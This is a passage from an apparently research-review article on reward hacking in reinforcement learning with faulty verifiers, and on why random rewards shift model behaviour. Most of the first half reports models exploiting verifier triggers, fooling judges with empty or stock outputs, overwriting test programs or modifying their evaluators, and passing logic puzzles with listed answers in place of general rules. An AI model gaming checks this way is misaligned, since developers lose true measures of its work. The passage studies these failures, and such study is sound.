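The trigger is also easier to repeat than a correct answer, because a model can start writing code in every response but can't get every sum right by producing more of what it wrote last time. In this example, responses with code always earn the reward, while those without code earn it only two times out of eight. As code becomes more common, overall accuracy approaches that of the responses with code, which is zero here.

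A trigger with a positive conditional advantage also spreads, but responses containing it are correct more often than average, so accuracy can rise too. Once nearly every response contains the trigger, they all earn a reward of 1 and learning plateaus.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, using a different three-token phrase as the trigger each time. They first sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model to measure how often each phrase appeared and its conditional advantage. These are four of the phrases they describe:

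| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases with positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. The other two phrases have almost the same negative conditional advantage, but one run finished close to the ideal level and the other collapsed. With "let me verify" as the trigger, the model learned to solve the sums without using the phrase. With "reason step by", which appears in the prompt, the model kept repeating the prompt and never answered.

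Initial frequency helps explain the difference. If responses are independent, a phrase that appears in 12.8% of responses will appear at least once in about 42% of groups of four, compared with about 22% for a phrase that appears in 5.9%. Training therefore has fewer chances to reinforce the rarer phrase before the model improves at arithmetic. As the model improves, responses without the phrase earn the reward more often, so using the phrase gives less of an advantage.

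The two phrases also differ in other ways, since a model can easily copy text from its prompt. But the wider set of runs shows a similar pattern, with frequent triggers with negative conditional advantage leading to collapse and rarer ones tending to die out. The researchers chose phrases over single tokens partly because phrases gave a more consistent trend, which makes the evidence slightly weaker than it looks. They also considered only phrases with initial frequencies between 5% and 15%, so even their "rare" triggers initially appeared in at least one response in 20.

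*Checking the Checkers* summarizes the finding as a drop in accuracy that follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but the four phrases don't fit this rule. The product is negative for "let me verify", yet that run finished above both runs with positive products. The sign of the advantage and the initial frequency have to be considered separately.

The researchers also made the "python" trigger unreliable. When the verifier accepted responses containing it only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run headed towards collapse at first, then began to recover after about step 100 and finished below the ideal level. When the verifier accepted them only half the time, the models no longer exploited the trigger, and training was close to ideal.

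*Checking the Checkers* attributes this last result to a conditional advantage that is too low. That can't be the reason, because conditional advantage uses the perfect verifier's scores and so doesn't depend on how often the faulty verifier accepts the trigger. A better explanation is that ordinary responses can earn more than the trigger when it works only some of the time. If wrong answers with code earn the reward half the time, ordinary responses earn more once their accuracy passes 50%. If code earns it 80% of the time, ordinary responses need an accuracy above 80%, which takes much longer to reach. If the trigger always works, ordinary responses can't earn more at any accuracy.

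### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

A verifier can have a low error rate at the start of training and still have an exploitable trigger. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's initial responses. Even if all of those responses were wrong, the verifier would have accepted only about 15% of wrong answers, giving a J of about 0.85. That run ended with a true reward of 0.02. But OLMo reached 87.4% with the verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, which had a J of only 0.5.

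In another example, Egashira and colleagues halved the near-miss verifier's range so that it accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that when the range extends equally in both directions, aiming for the correct answer leaves the most room for error. If the verifier accepts only overestimates, aiming somewhat too high is safer, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer.

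Measuring J again during training would help, because J falls towards zero as a trigger spreads. Rad and colleagues allow for this, noting that their formula describes the direction of learning at each moment. But even a newly measured J can mislead, because it treats all wrong answers alike. In the example with ten responses and a negative conditional advantage, the verifier accepts both correct answers and two of the eight wrong ones, so J is 0.75. The formula predicts improvement, although training has already begun to favour a behaviour that never gives the right answer.

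The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. But near-miss verifiers made it collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. The researchers suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding those answers did little to encourage improvement.

Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain length range, training was usually only delayed, and the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3. The result was closer to a plateau when the range was wider, and therefore easier to hit, or when it was near 300 tokens, about the length responses reached with a perfect verifier.

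Verifier errors can also interact. In one experiment, the verifier rejected all English responses and otherwise accepted any response containing "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely with the same verifier.

Using the perfect verifier occasionally can repair some of the damage. Using it once every ten steps was mostly enough to make learning slow down rather than plateau, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Because the faulty verifier then accepted everything, the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

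The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other variants of GRPO and the larger OLMo3-32B. But all the experiments used one arithmetic task and hand-designed errors. The researchers note that a real verifier may have several interacting faults, which may depend on the prompt as well as the response. They also say the findings still need testing on code generation, formal reasoning and rewards based on written grading criteria.

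Conditional advantage is hard to use in practice for a related reason, since calculating it requires correct scores. A developer could get these by checking a sample of responses by hand, but would also need to know which trigger to look for.

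## Why some loopholes are never exploited

A training run can finish without reward hacking because the reward is decided by a coin toss, which no model can exploit however long training lasts. It can also finish that way because the model never uses a fault in the verifier, though a different model or a longer run might have found it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the "python" trigger ruined two models but had no effect on a third, which never wrote the word.

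Whether training reinforces a trigger depends on how often the policy produces it and how well it pays compared with everything else the policy does. For a given prompt, let f be the share of rollouts that contain the trigger, and s the share of those that earn a reward of 1. In a large group, a rollout with the trigger has an average advantage of s − V_train, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Averaged over all rollouts, the trigger's total push is

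$$f\,(s - V_{\text{train}}).$$

Suppose a trigger appears in 2% of responses and always earns the reward, while the policy as a whole earns it 30% of the time. Training then reinforces the trigger with a push of 0.02 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.014. If the policy gets better at the task and earns the reward 90% of the time, the push falls to 0.002. If the trigger works only half the time, the push starts at 0.004 and turns negative once the policy's average reward passes 50%.

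A loophole can stay unused because the policy never produces the trigger, because the trigger earns reward too unreliably, or because doing the task properly earns just as much. All of these conditions can change. But with a coin-toss reward, s equals V_train for every behaviour, so the average push is zero whatever the policy does.

### Producing the trigger by chance

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. If a trigger has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a response, and a run samples 1,024 responses per step for 500 steps, the chance that it appears even once is about 40%. A single appearance produces only one small update toward the trigger, which later updates can easily undo.

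*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses how many rewards training needs to learn correct answers, using a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. The number grows with 1/α, where α is the probability that the model being sampled gives the correct response. If the model does no better than guessing among k options for each of N tokens, α is k^(−N). With 100 options and ten tokens, that is one in 10²⁰. The theorem assumes a single correct response per prompt, so applying it to loopholes is an inference. But policy gradients update the model in the same way whether a rewarded answer is right or wrong, so loopholes that require a long and unusual response should be much harder to find than those that require a short or common one.

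Some language-model judges wrongly accept very short outputs. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge accepted generic opening phrases, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". It also reports that five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed in *AdvJudge-Zero*, by Li, Wu and Liu, mostly onto empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. An empty response is about the easiest exploit to find by chance, since the model only has to stop immediately. Even so, half the runs did not collapse, so a single run without hacking is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

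In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted faults in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and medical tasks from HealthBench. One judge scored each response against written criteria, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The four features were specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. Each run used one dataset and one feature, for a total of eight runs.

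The researchers considered hacking to have started once the total score had separated from the first judge's score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones and below 1 if it was less common.

| Rewarded feature | Tasks | Early odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
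|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Specific words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Specific words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing phrases | VerInstruct | Not given | Never |
| Format | HealthBench | Not given | Never |

Hacking mostly began earlier when the feature tended to accompany good work. Wang and colleagues suggest that training then reinforces the feature along with the good work, making the feature more common. This explanation is plausible but rests on six runs, and the two in which hacking began latest both involve self-praise, which may be unusual for some other reason.

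The model never exploited two of the features on one set of tasks, but it did exploit each of them on the other. Blessing phrases took over by step 68 on medical questions but never did on instruction-following tasks, although the model and the size of the bonus were the same. Wang and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that these behaviours are too rare in the domains where hacking did not occur, and that the model might need many more steps to discover them.

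A model may also find a trigger but have trouble producing it consistently. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the required format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. In the VerInstruct run that rewarded the format, it took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of responses. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made almost no difference.

Earlier training can also trigger hacking. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. The researchers first trained six models on example responses, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

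Two of eight models learned to hack without seeing the examples, so we can't conclude from so few models that exposure makes hacking more common. Exposure may make the damage worse, since the true reward merely levelled off in the two unexposed models that hacked. It is unclear why the other four exposed models didn't hack. They may have seen too few examples to be likely to try it, or their attempts may have failed.

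### Loopholes that pay on only a few problems

The loopholes in *AdvJudge-Zero* and Khalifa's experiments work on many problems, but a bug that gets past weak unit tests for one problem will usually be no use on the next. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied the tests that come with MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. It found no growth in accepted faulty programs over 400 steps, then trained two models from scratch for 800 steps, with three random seeds each.

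The share of rewarded programs that were faulty did not rise in either model. The evidence for this is fairly strong for deepseek-coder-1.3b, where the study had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. It is weak for Llama-3.2-1B, where the study would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points over the whole run.

Training did reinforce the faulty programs. In the 400-step runs, every passing program was faulty in 12% to 14% of the groups that had at least one, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to faulty code. But there was little sign of a common trick. The most persistent error appeared in 55 genuinely wrong programs, all different. For nine of the eleven recurring errors examined, the same wrong output was at least as common before training, among the untrained models' accepted faulty programs. Training seems to have selected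 errors that the models already made.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known result to describe what pure selection would look like. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting policy π_ref. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. If a model starts with 30% correct answers, 10% wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 60% that it rejects, training with a very small penalty takes it to 75% correct and 25% wrong. Wrong answers become more common overall, but their share of accepted responses stays at a quarter. The MBPP runs used no such penalty, so the formula doesn't strictly apply, but their roughly constant share of faulty programs resembles this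 outcome.

Actual training can depart from pure selection because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. Suppose the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on a share u of prompts, and the model gives that answer equally often on all of them. Where the verifier accepts it, its average advantage is 1 − V_train, and elsewhere it is −V_train. Across all prompts, the average is

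$$u(1 - V_{\text{train}}) - (1-u)V_{\text{train}} = u - V_{\text{train}}.$$

If an update on one prompt affects all the others equally, training makes a wrong answer less likely when it earns reward on few prompts and more likely when it earns reward on most. Li and colleagues derive a more general version of this result, which weights each prompt by how often the model gives the wrong answer there and how strongly an update on that prompt affects the others.

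Researchers tested this idea by training a transformer of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. On each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate stayed constant. They varied only how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded responses were wrong. With GRPO, this figure fell by 10 percentage points when each accepted wrong answer worked on a single problem, and rose by 66 points when one wrong answer worked on all 64. The change switched from a decrease to an increase when about 27% of the problems shared the answer.

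The researchers also tested giving each problem its own copy of the network, using exact gradients instead of sampled rollouts. The effect of sharing a wrong answer then disappeared, which is good evidence that shared parameters cause it. The optimizer's step size also matters. At the step size selected for these runs, the wrong answer that worked on every problem gained 3 points on average, well within the margin of error. With steps three times as large, it gained 60 points. At the largest step sizes, even wrong answers that worked on only one problem became more common.

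Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the MBPP loopholes did not spread while overwriting the test program did in some of Khalifa's models. Each MBPP loophole applies to only one problem, while a model that can overwrite the tests can pass any problem. They haven't measured this hypothesis in either setting. The match is also imperfect, because the small model's single-problem errors became much rarer under GRPO, while most of the MBPP models' errors stayed about as common.

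The number of errors a verifier makes can therefore be a poor guide to which ones to fix. In another experiment with the small transformer, two repairs removed the same number of accepted wrong answers across the problems. One repair removed a wrong answer that was accepted on every problem, while the other removed scattered errors. Final accuracy was up to 38 points higher with the first repair.

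### When honest work pays badly

Models rarely earn the reward honestly on hard problems, so one would expect more hacking there. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. The model is given descriptions of several trains and the direction each one travels, and has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right directions for the trains in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing each train's direction (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on).

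The researchers detect such lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again, since a general rule still works after the names change but a list of the old names doesn't. They trained two copies of OLMo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the renaming check. In the first copy, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

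They also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty. The models used 498 shortcuts, 458 of them on the harder half. On the hardest 250 puzzles, GPT-5 solved 50% properly and used one shortcut, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano solved 3% properly and used 184. This fits the idea that models take more shortcuts when they can rarely solve a problem properly. However, GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, and OpenAI has not published how it trained these models.

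Models that fail to solve a task honestly do not always exploit a loophole, however. OLMo-3 32B solved only 2% of the hardest puzzles but used no shortcuts. It was trained with RLVR, so such training does not always produce shortcuts, although Helff and colleagues found them only in RLVR-trained models and describe them as specific to those models.

A model can also try a loophole, give it up and come back to it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Wu and Tang saw this in programming tasks where the model could modify its own evaluator. Early attempts failed and became less common, but hacking later returned and succeeded, most readily when honest solutions seldom earned a reward. Phi-4-mini ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. A trigger that doesn't yet work has an s of zero, so training discourages it. But if V_train is also close to zero, training discourages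 it only weakly, and a trigger that works even occasionally can earn more reward than honest work.

### How an unused loophole can open

A model that doesn't exploit a loophole can start to do so with more training. Helff and colleagues saw almost no sign of hacking in the first 200 steps of their training run. They also tested OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B, and found 13 shortcuts in the 1,000 puzzles where the earlier model had none. Finding none in 1,000 puzzles is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a training batch of 1,024 similar responses would contain about three shortcuts for the optimizer to reinforce.

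A stronger model may be able to produce a trigger that a weaker one could not, but it may also have less to gain from it. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano suggests that greater ability can reduce cheating, but giving a model more computation can increase it. When Helff and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of the hardest puzzles it solved rose from 8% to 44%, but its shortcuts across all puzzles also rose, from none to more than 80.

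New training data can open a loophole by making the trigger more common, as the blessing phrases suggest, or by making honest success rarer. Fixing the loopholes a model has already used doesn't rule this out. *Checking the Checkers* reports that *AdvJudge-Zero* retrained its judges to reject the strings that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search then found other strings that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

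None of these changes can make a random reward exploitable, as long as every response gets a fresh coin toss. If a program instead calculated the reward from the text of the response, the results could look random, but the same text would always get the same reward. The model could then raise its score by repeating responses that had earned a 1.

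## How the optimizer turns random rewards into changed behaviour

When a coin toss decides the reward for each response, no behaviour earns more than any other on average, but training still changes the policy. Some of the change is due to chance, because a run has a limited number of tosses and they don't balance exactly. Researchers disagree about whether GRPO also pushes the policy in a consistent direction, and about whether clipping causes that push.

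### Zero on average, but not in any one run

When rewards are random, a rollout's expected advantage is zero at any reward probability, because every rollout in a group has the same expected advantage and the group's advantages sum to zero.

The first update from a fresh batch multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction that makes the rollout more likely. Because the toss ignores the response, the expectation splits into two factors:

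$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

But the individual advantages are far from zero. Chen and colleagues calculate that their average size is 0.967 when rewards are fair coin flips and groups have 16 responses. A perfect verifier would produce advantages of the same size on a problem the model solves half the time. Individual responses therefore affect the update as strongly under random rewards as under real ones, but in no consistent direction.

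A small example shows what this does to a policy. Suppose a model answers a problem with code 80% of the time and in prose 20% of the time, and one parameter θ, the log-odds of code, controls the choice. At the start, θ is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. For a group of five rollouts, the gradient works out so that θ changes by the learning rate times one fifth of the total advantage of the code rollouts. With a learning rate of 1, which is far too large for real training but makes the movement visible, four groups might go like this:

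| Group | Rewards | Total advantage of code | Share of code afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code 1, 0, 1, 0; prose 0 | +0.82 | 82.5% |
| 2 | Code 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| 3 | Code 0, 1, 0; prose 1, 1 | −1.63 | 77.3% |
| 4 | Code 1, 1, 0, 1; prose 0 | +1.22 | 81.3% |

The second group contains only code, so it can't shift the balance between the two kinds. In the third, both prose rollouts were rewarded, which outweighed everything before it. Code rollouts received nine of the eleven rewards but also seven of the nine zeros, so being common gave code no advantage. If every coin had landed the other way, the same rollouts would have left the share of code at 78.7% instead of 81.3%. The two outcomes are equally likely and the average change in θ is zero, but the policy moves in both cases.

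Over many updates, these movements form a random walk. If each update changes θ by 0.1 in a random direction, 100 updates typically change it by about 1, because the distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A change of 1 would move the share of code from 80% to about 92% or 60%, depending on the direction. The average of these is 76%, below the starting share, because the probability is a curved function of θ. Average behaviour can therefore change even when the expected update is zero.

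### How clipping could add a direction

The calculation so far covers only the first update from each batch. By later updates, some tokens' probabilities have changed, so clipping can act on them.

Suppose earlier updates have raised a token's ratio above 1.2. If the token's own rollout wins its toss, clipping removes the upward push. If it loses, the downward push remains in full, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8 the situation is reversed. Writing a for the average of the positive part of the advantage, which is about 0.48 with fair coins and groups of 16, the average push on the token's ratio is

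$$\begin{cases} -a & \text{if } \rho_t > 1+\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho_t \le 1+\epsilon \\ +a & \text{if } \rho_t < 1-\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

This assumes that the rollout's own reward has not yet influenced the ratio, which is true if training uses each rollout for only one update.

Clipping therefore tends to push a token back towards its old probability, but Shao and colleagues point out that it doesn't affect all tokens equally. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping never pushes this token down, but does push it up if it falls below 0.68. Any token above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, is in the same position. A token with probability 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so the downward push begins after a gain of only 0.004. Other updates can still carry it past 0.024, because clipping removes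 the incentive to go higher but doesn't cap the probability.

A behaviour doesn't have to be that common to benefit. In the example with code and prose, prose reaches its upper limit of 24% when code falls to 76%, and its lower limit of 16% when code rises to 84%. (Code's own limits, 64% and 96%, are further away.) In log-odds, 76% is 0.23 below the starting point and 84% is 0.27 above it, so a random walk tends to sooner reach 76%, where clipping pushes the policy back towards code. This push is also about a third stronger than the opposite push at 84%, because its effect on θ is proportional to 0.76 × 0.24 at 76% and 0.84 × 0.16 at 84%. On balance, clipping favours the behaviour that was already more common.

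DAPO's developers had noticed a related effect with real rewards. According to Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post, they found that the upper limit leaves the probabilities of unlikely tokens little room to grow, so they raised it to keep the model's outputs varied.

### Training with clipping removed

If clipping gives the updates their direction, removing it should remove the gain. Shao and colleagues tested this in three ways: they switched clipping off in the code, enlarged each update to use the whole batch, and shrank the batch to the size of one update. The last two leave a single update per batch, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

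With clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python rose from 65% of responses to as much as 95.6%, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points. None of the three unclipped alternatives reproduced these increases in 650 steps. Their results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs gained or lost accuracy by chance.

Two of the three methods for removing clipping also cut the number of updates per batch from eight to one, which gives a random walk fewer steps. Only the third method, switching clipping off in the code, isolates the effect of clipping.

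In another of the researchers' experiments, accuracy rose even with a reward probability of 0.001, which clipping does not easily explain. At that probability, an average batch has only about one group of rollouts that contains any reward. There is then little to clip, because ratios move away from 1 only after an earlier update from the same batch. Clipping could still contribute if the software split a group's rollouts across several updates, or if optimizer momentum kept changing the parameters between rewards.

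The size of the gain also varied between reports of the experiment. In May 2025, Interconnects reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 19.8 for the format reward. The paper posted in June reported 21.4 and 13.8, so the gain from random rewards was now the larger of the two.

### The objection that clipping is too weak

In a December 2025 paper that appeared at ICLR 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that clipping can't account for the gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with Shao and colleagues' hyperparameters and measured how often tokens exceeded the upper clipping limit. About 0.1% of tokens did, or about four in a 4,096-token response, and the rate never exceeded 0.2%.

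They also prove a bound on the size of the effect. For their settings, the unclipped objective, which is the sum of ρ_t × Â over a response's tokens, is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction that the upper clipping limit makes to it. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

That conclusion is stronger than the bound supports, because the bound compares values of the objective, while training follows its gradient. If a token's ratio is 1.25, clipping lowers its contribution from 1.25 to 1.20 times the advantage, a change of only 4%, but removes the token's gradient entirely.

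The bound also compares only sizes, not directions. Suppose each update combines a push of size 17 in a random direction with a push of size 1 in a constant direction. After n updates, the random pushes add up to about 17√n and the constant ones to n, so the two totals are equal after about 289 updates. Shao and colleagues' 300-step runs contained 2,400 updates, by which point the constant total would be almost three times the random one. Nobody has shown that the clipping bias is that large or that consistent, but the bound doesn't rule it out.

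Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained the model several times with clipping and several times without it. Accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it, so clipping evidently isn't necessary for a gain. They attribute the gains instead to how strong the model already is on the task.

The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both groups saw accuracy rise in some unclipped runs. Their results differ mainly with clipping, where Shao and colleagues' model improved at all four non-zero reward probabilities they tried. If accuracy had been equally likely to rise or fall in each run, it would still have risen in all four one time in 16.

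### What clipping does to entropy

Clipping has a clearer effect on the entropy of the model's output, meaning how varied it is. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the lower and upper clipping limits separately in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Random rewards are useful for this because they have no first-order effect on entropy themselves, so any first-order change must come from clipping.

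When a rare token's probability rises above its upper limit, updates push it down on average, which returns probability to the common tokens and lowers entropy. When it falls below its lower limit, updates push it up on average and entropy rises. Park and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which one token has nearly all the probability at each position. Language models come fairly close to that condition. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before training, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions. In a model with freshly initialized weights, where all tokens are about equally likely, training on random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

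When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on random rewards, with three random seeds for each setting, tightening the upper clipping limit lowered entropy and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both limits at the usual 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, so entropy fell. It also fell in Llama and OLMo models.

The proofs assume simpler optimizers than the ones people use, so Park and colleagues also checked the result with AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on correct rewards for one update, copied its complete state, and made the second update from that copy in four ways. Compared with no clipping, the upper limit alone lowered entropy by 0.0016, the lower limit alone raised it by 0.0005, and both together lowered it by 0.0009. These changes are tiny, but a training run repeats them thousands of times.

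Chen and colleagues likewise found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. A first-order calculation predicts no change without clipping, so they worked out the next term. For a choice between two options, this term makes entropy fall on average if the more likely option has a probability below 82.4%, and rise if it is above.

The example with code and prose is just inside the range where entropy falls. If θ moves up or down by 0.5 with equal probability, average entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.497. Starting from 95% code, the same change raises average entropy from 0.199 to 0.208, because moving toward prose adds more entropy than moving toward code removes. Most positions in a language model's output are at least that lopsided, so one would roughly expect entropy to rise without clipping, although the 82.4% threshold strictly applies only to two options.

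### Lower entropy and higher accuracy

Park and colleagues describe falling entropy as the consistent driver of training on random rewards. But lower entropy doesn't reliably raise accuracy, so their account doesn't reconcile the clipping explanation with the measured results.

Entropy fell in the Llama and OLMo models as well as in Qwen, but Shao and colleagues found that random rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo or made them worse. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, saw accuracy improve while entropy rose. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping on past AIME problems, which are harder than its usual training questions. After 20 passes through the data, its accuracy had fluctuated but improved little. In another example, the policy became nearly deterministic and settled on a poor solution.

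Results with correct rewards are similar. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of clipping limits and found no clear relationship between entropy and average accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. However, higher entropy was strongly associated with a higher chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right.

Clipping with the usual limits probably makes a pretrained model more certain, even when the rewards are random. Whether the model becomes more accurate depends on which behaviours it becomes more certain of. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' account of common habits growing stronger, but it doesn't establish that clipping caused the 21-point gain they reported.

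### Do random rewards reliably help?

Oertell and colleagues question whether random rewards reliably improve performance. They tested four training algorithms with random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using problems from the MATH dataset. With random rewards, an algorithm that follows the true gradient should not change average performance.

The algorithms RLoo and REBEL improved the model when given correct rewards and left its performance about the same when given random ones. RLoo compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group and uses no clipping. REBEL fits the difference in reward between two responses to the change in their relative probabilities. GRPO and the older PPO, which both use clipping, changed performance considerably when given random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. With GRPO, accuracy rose with one random seed and fell with another.

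The same researchers also trained a policy to choose between two options with equal expected rewards. GRPO tended to favour whichever option the policy was more likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not. This supports Shao and colleagues' claim that GRPO can favour existing habits, but Oertell and colleagues dispute that this effect reliably improves a language model's reasoning.

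One proposed explanation is that the changes come from shortcuts in GRPO and PPO, such as clipping or normalization. If each rollout's reward is an independent coin toss, normalization can't bias the average advantage, so clipping is the more likely cause. But then it is unclear why Chen and colleagues' model changed so much with clipping off, while RLoo left performance flat. RLoo doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so with fair coins its advantages are about half the size of GRPO's. This might slow its random walk, though optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient and would cancel much of the difference.

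Shao and colleagues came closest to replying in February 2026, when they revised their paper, keeping the clipping explanation and moving it into the abstract. They also give clipping bias as the explanation in the version published at ICML. Chen and colleagues respond to both sides and argue that random rewards can help a strong enough model, but that clipping is not the reason.

### Differences that could explain the conflict

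Two laboratories that both report a clip ratio of 0.2 can have very different amounts of clipping if they make different numbers of updates per batch, because the number of updates determines how far the probability ratios can move. The software can also affect clipping, because the program that generates rollouts and the one that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which changes the ratios.

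The prompts also differed. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official system prompt, while Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of verl, a training framework. Both prompts ask for a boxed answer, but the difference may still matter because this model is very sensitive to its prompt.

The studies differed in their training questions and in their models' abilities. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found no steady improvement from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, whereas *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards can work without contamination if the model is already good at the task.

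Whether a run counts as a success can also depend on when it stops. Chen and colleagues used random rewards without clipping to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and performance dropped sharply.

Small tests add further noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that some popular mathematics benchmarks have only 30 to 40 questions, so a single answer can change the score by more than three points, and that scores often differ by ten points or more between random seeds. MATH-500 is less noisy. At 50% accuracy, the standard error from using 500 questions is about 2.2 points, so a 20-point change means the model really did change, though another training run might not change in the same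 way.

The number of runs may therefore matter more than any of these differences. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, half of the OLMo 2 runs with a mathematics instruction changed by more than ten points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 15 points. If other models vary as much, an experiment would need about nine runs with clipping and nine without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect, and about 140 of each to detect a five-point effect. Chen and colleagues averaged six runs per model when they compared models, and Oertell and colleagues based their conclusion about GRPO on a handful of seeds. These are enough runs to show that random rewards can raise or lower a model's score, but too few to determine how much of the change clipping causes.

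## Why the change helps some models and not others

Random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not the Llama and OLMo 2 models that Shao and colleagues trained in the same way. The rewards were coin tosses in every case, so the difference must come from the models, their prompts or the test. Researchers have offered four explanations, and more than one could be true. Training might strengthen a habit that happens to be useful, or it might bring out answers the model had memorized. Strong models might lose less when training rewards wrong responses. Or a model might have reached a stage where many kinds of further training can help it.

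### Solving problems in code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers a mathematics question by writing a Python program and predicting its output, because it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that, before training, 60.9% of its MATH-500 responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to more than 90%.

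If random rewards make common habits more common, they should improve a model whose usual method is also its best one, but not a model whose usual method works poorly. Random rewards failed to improve the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote code in 92% of its responses but got only 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of its responses without code. The Llama models wrote almost no code, so they had no such habit to strengthen.

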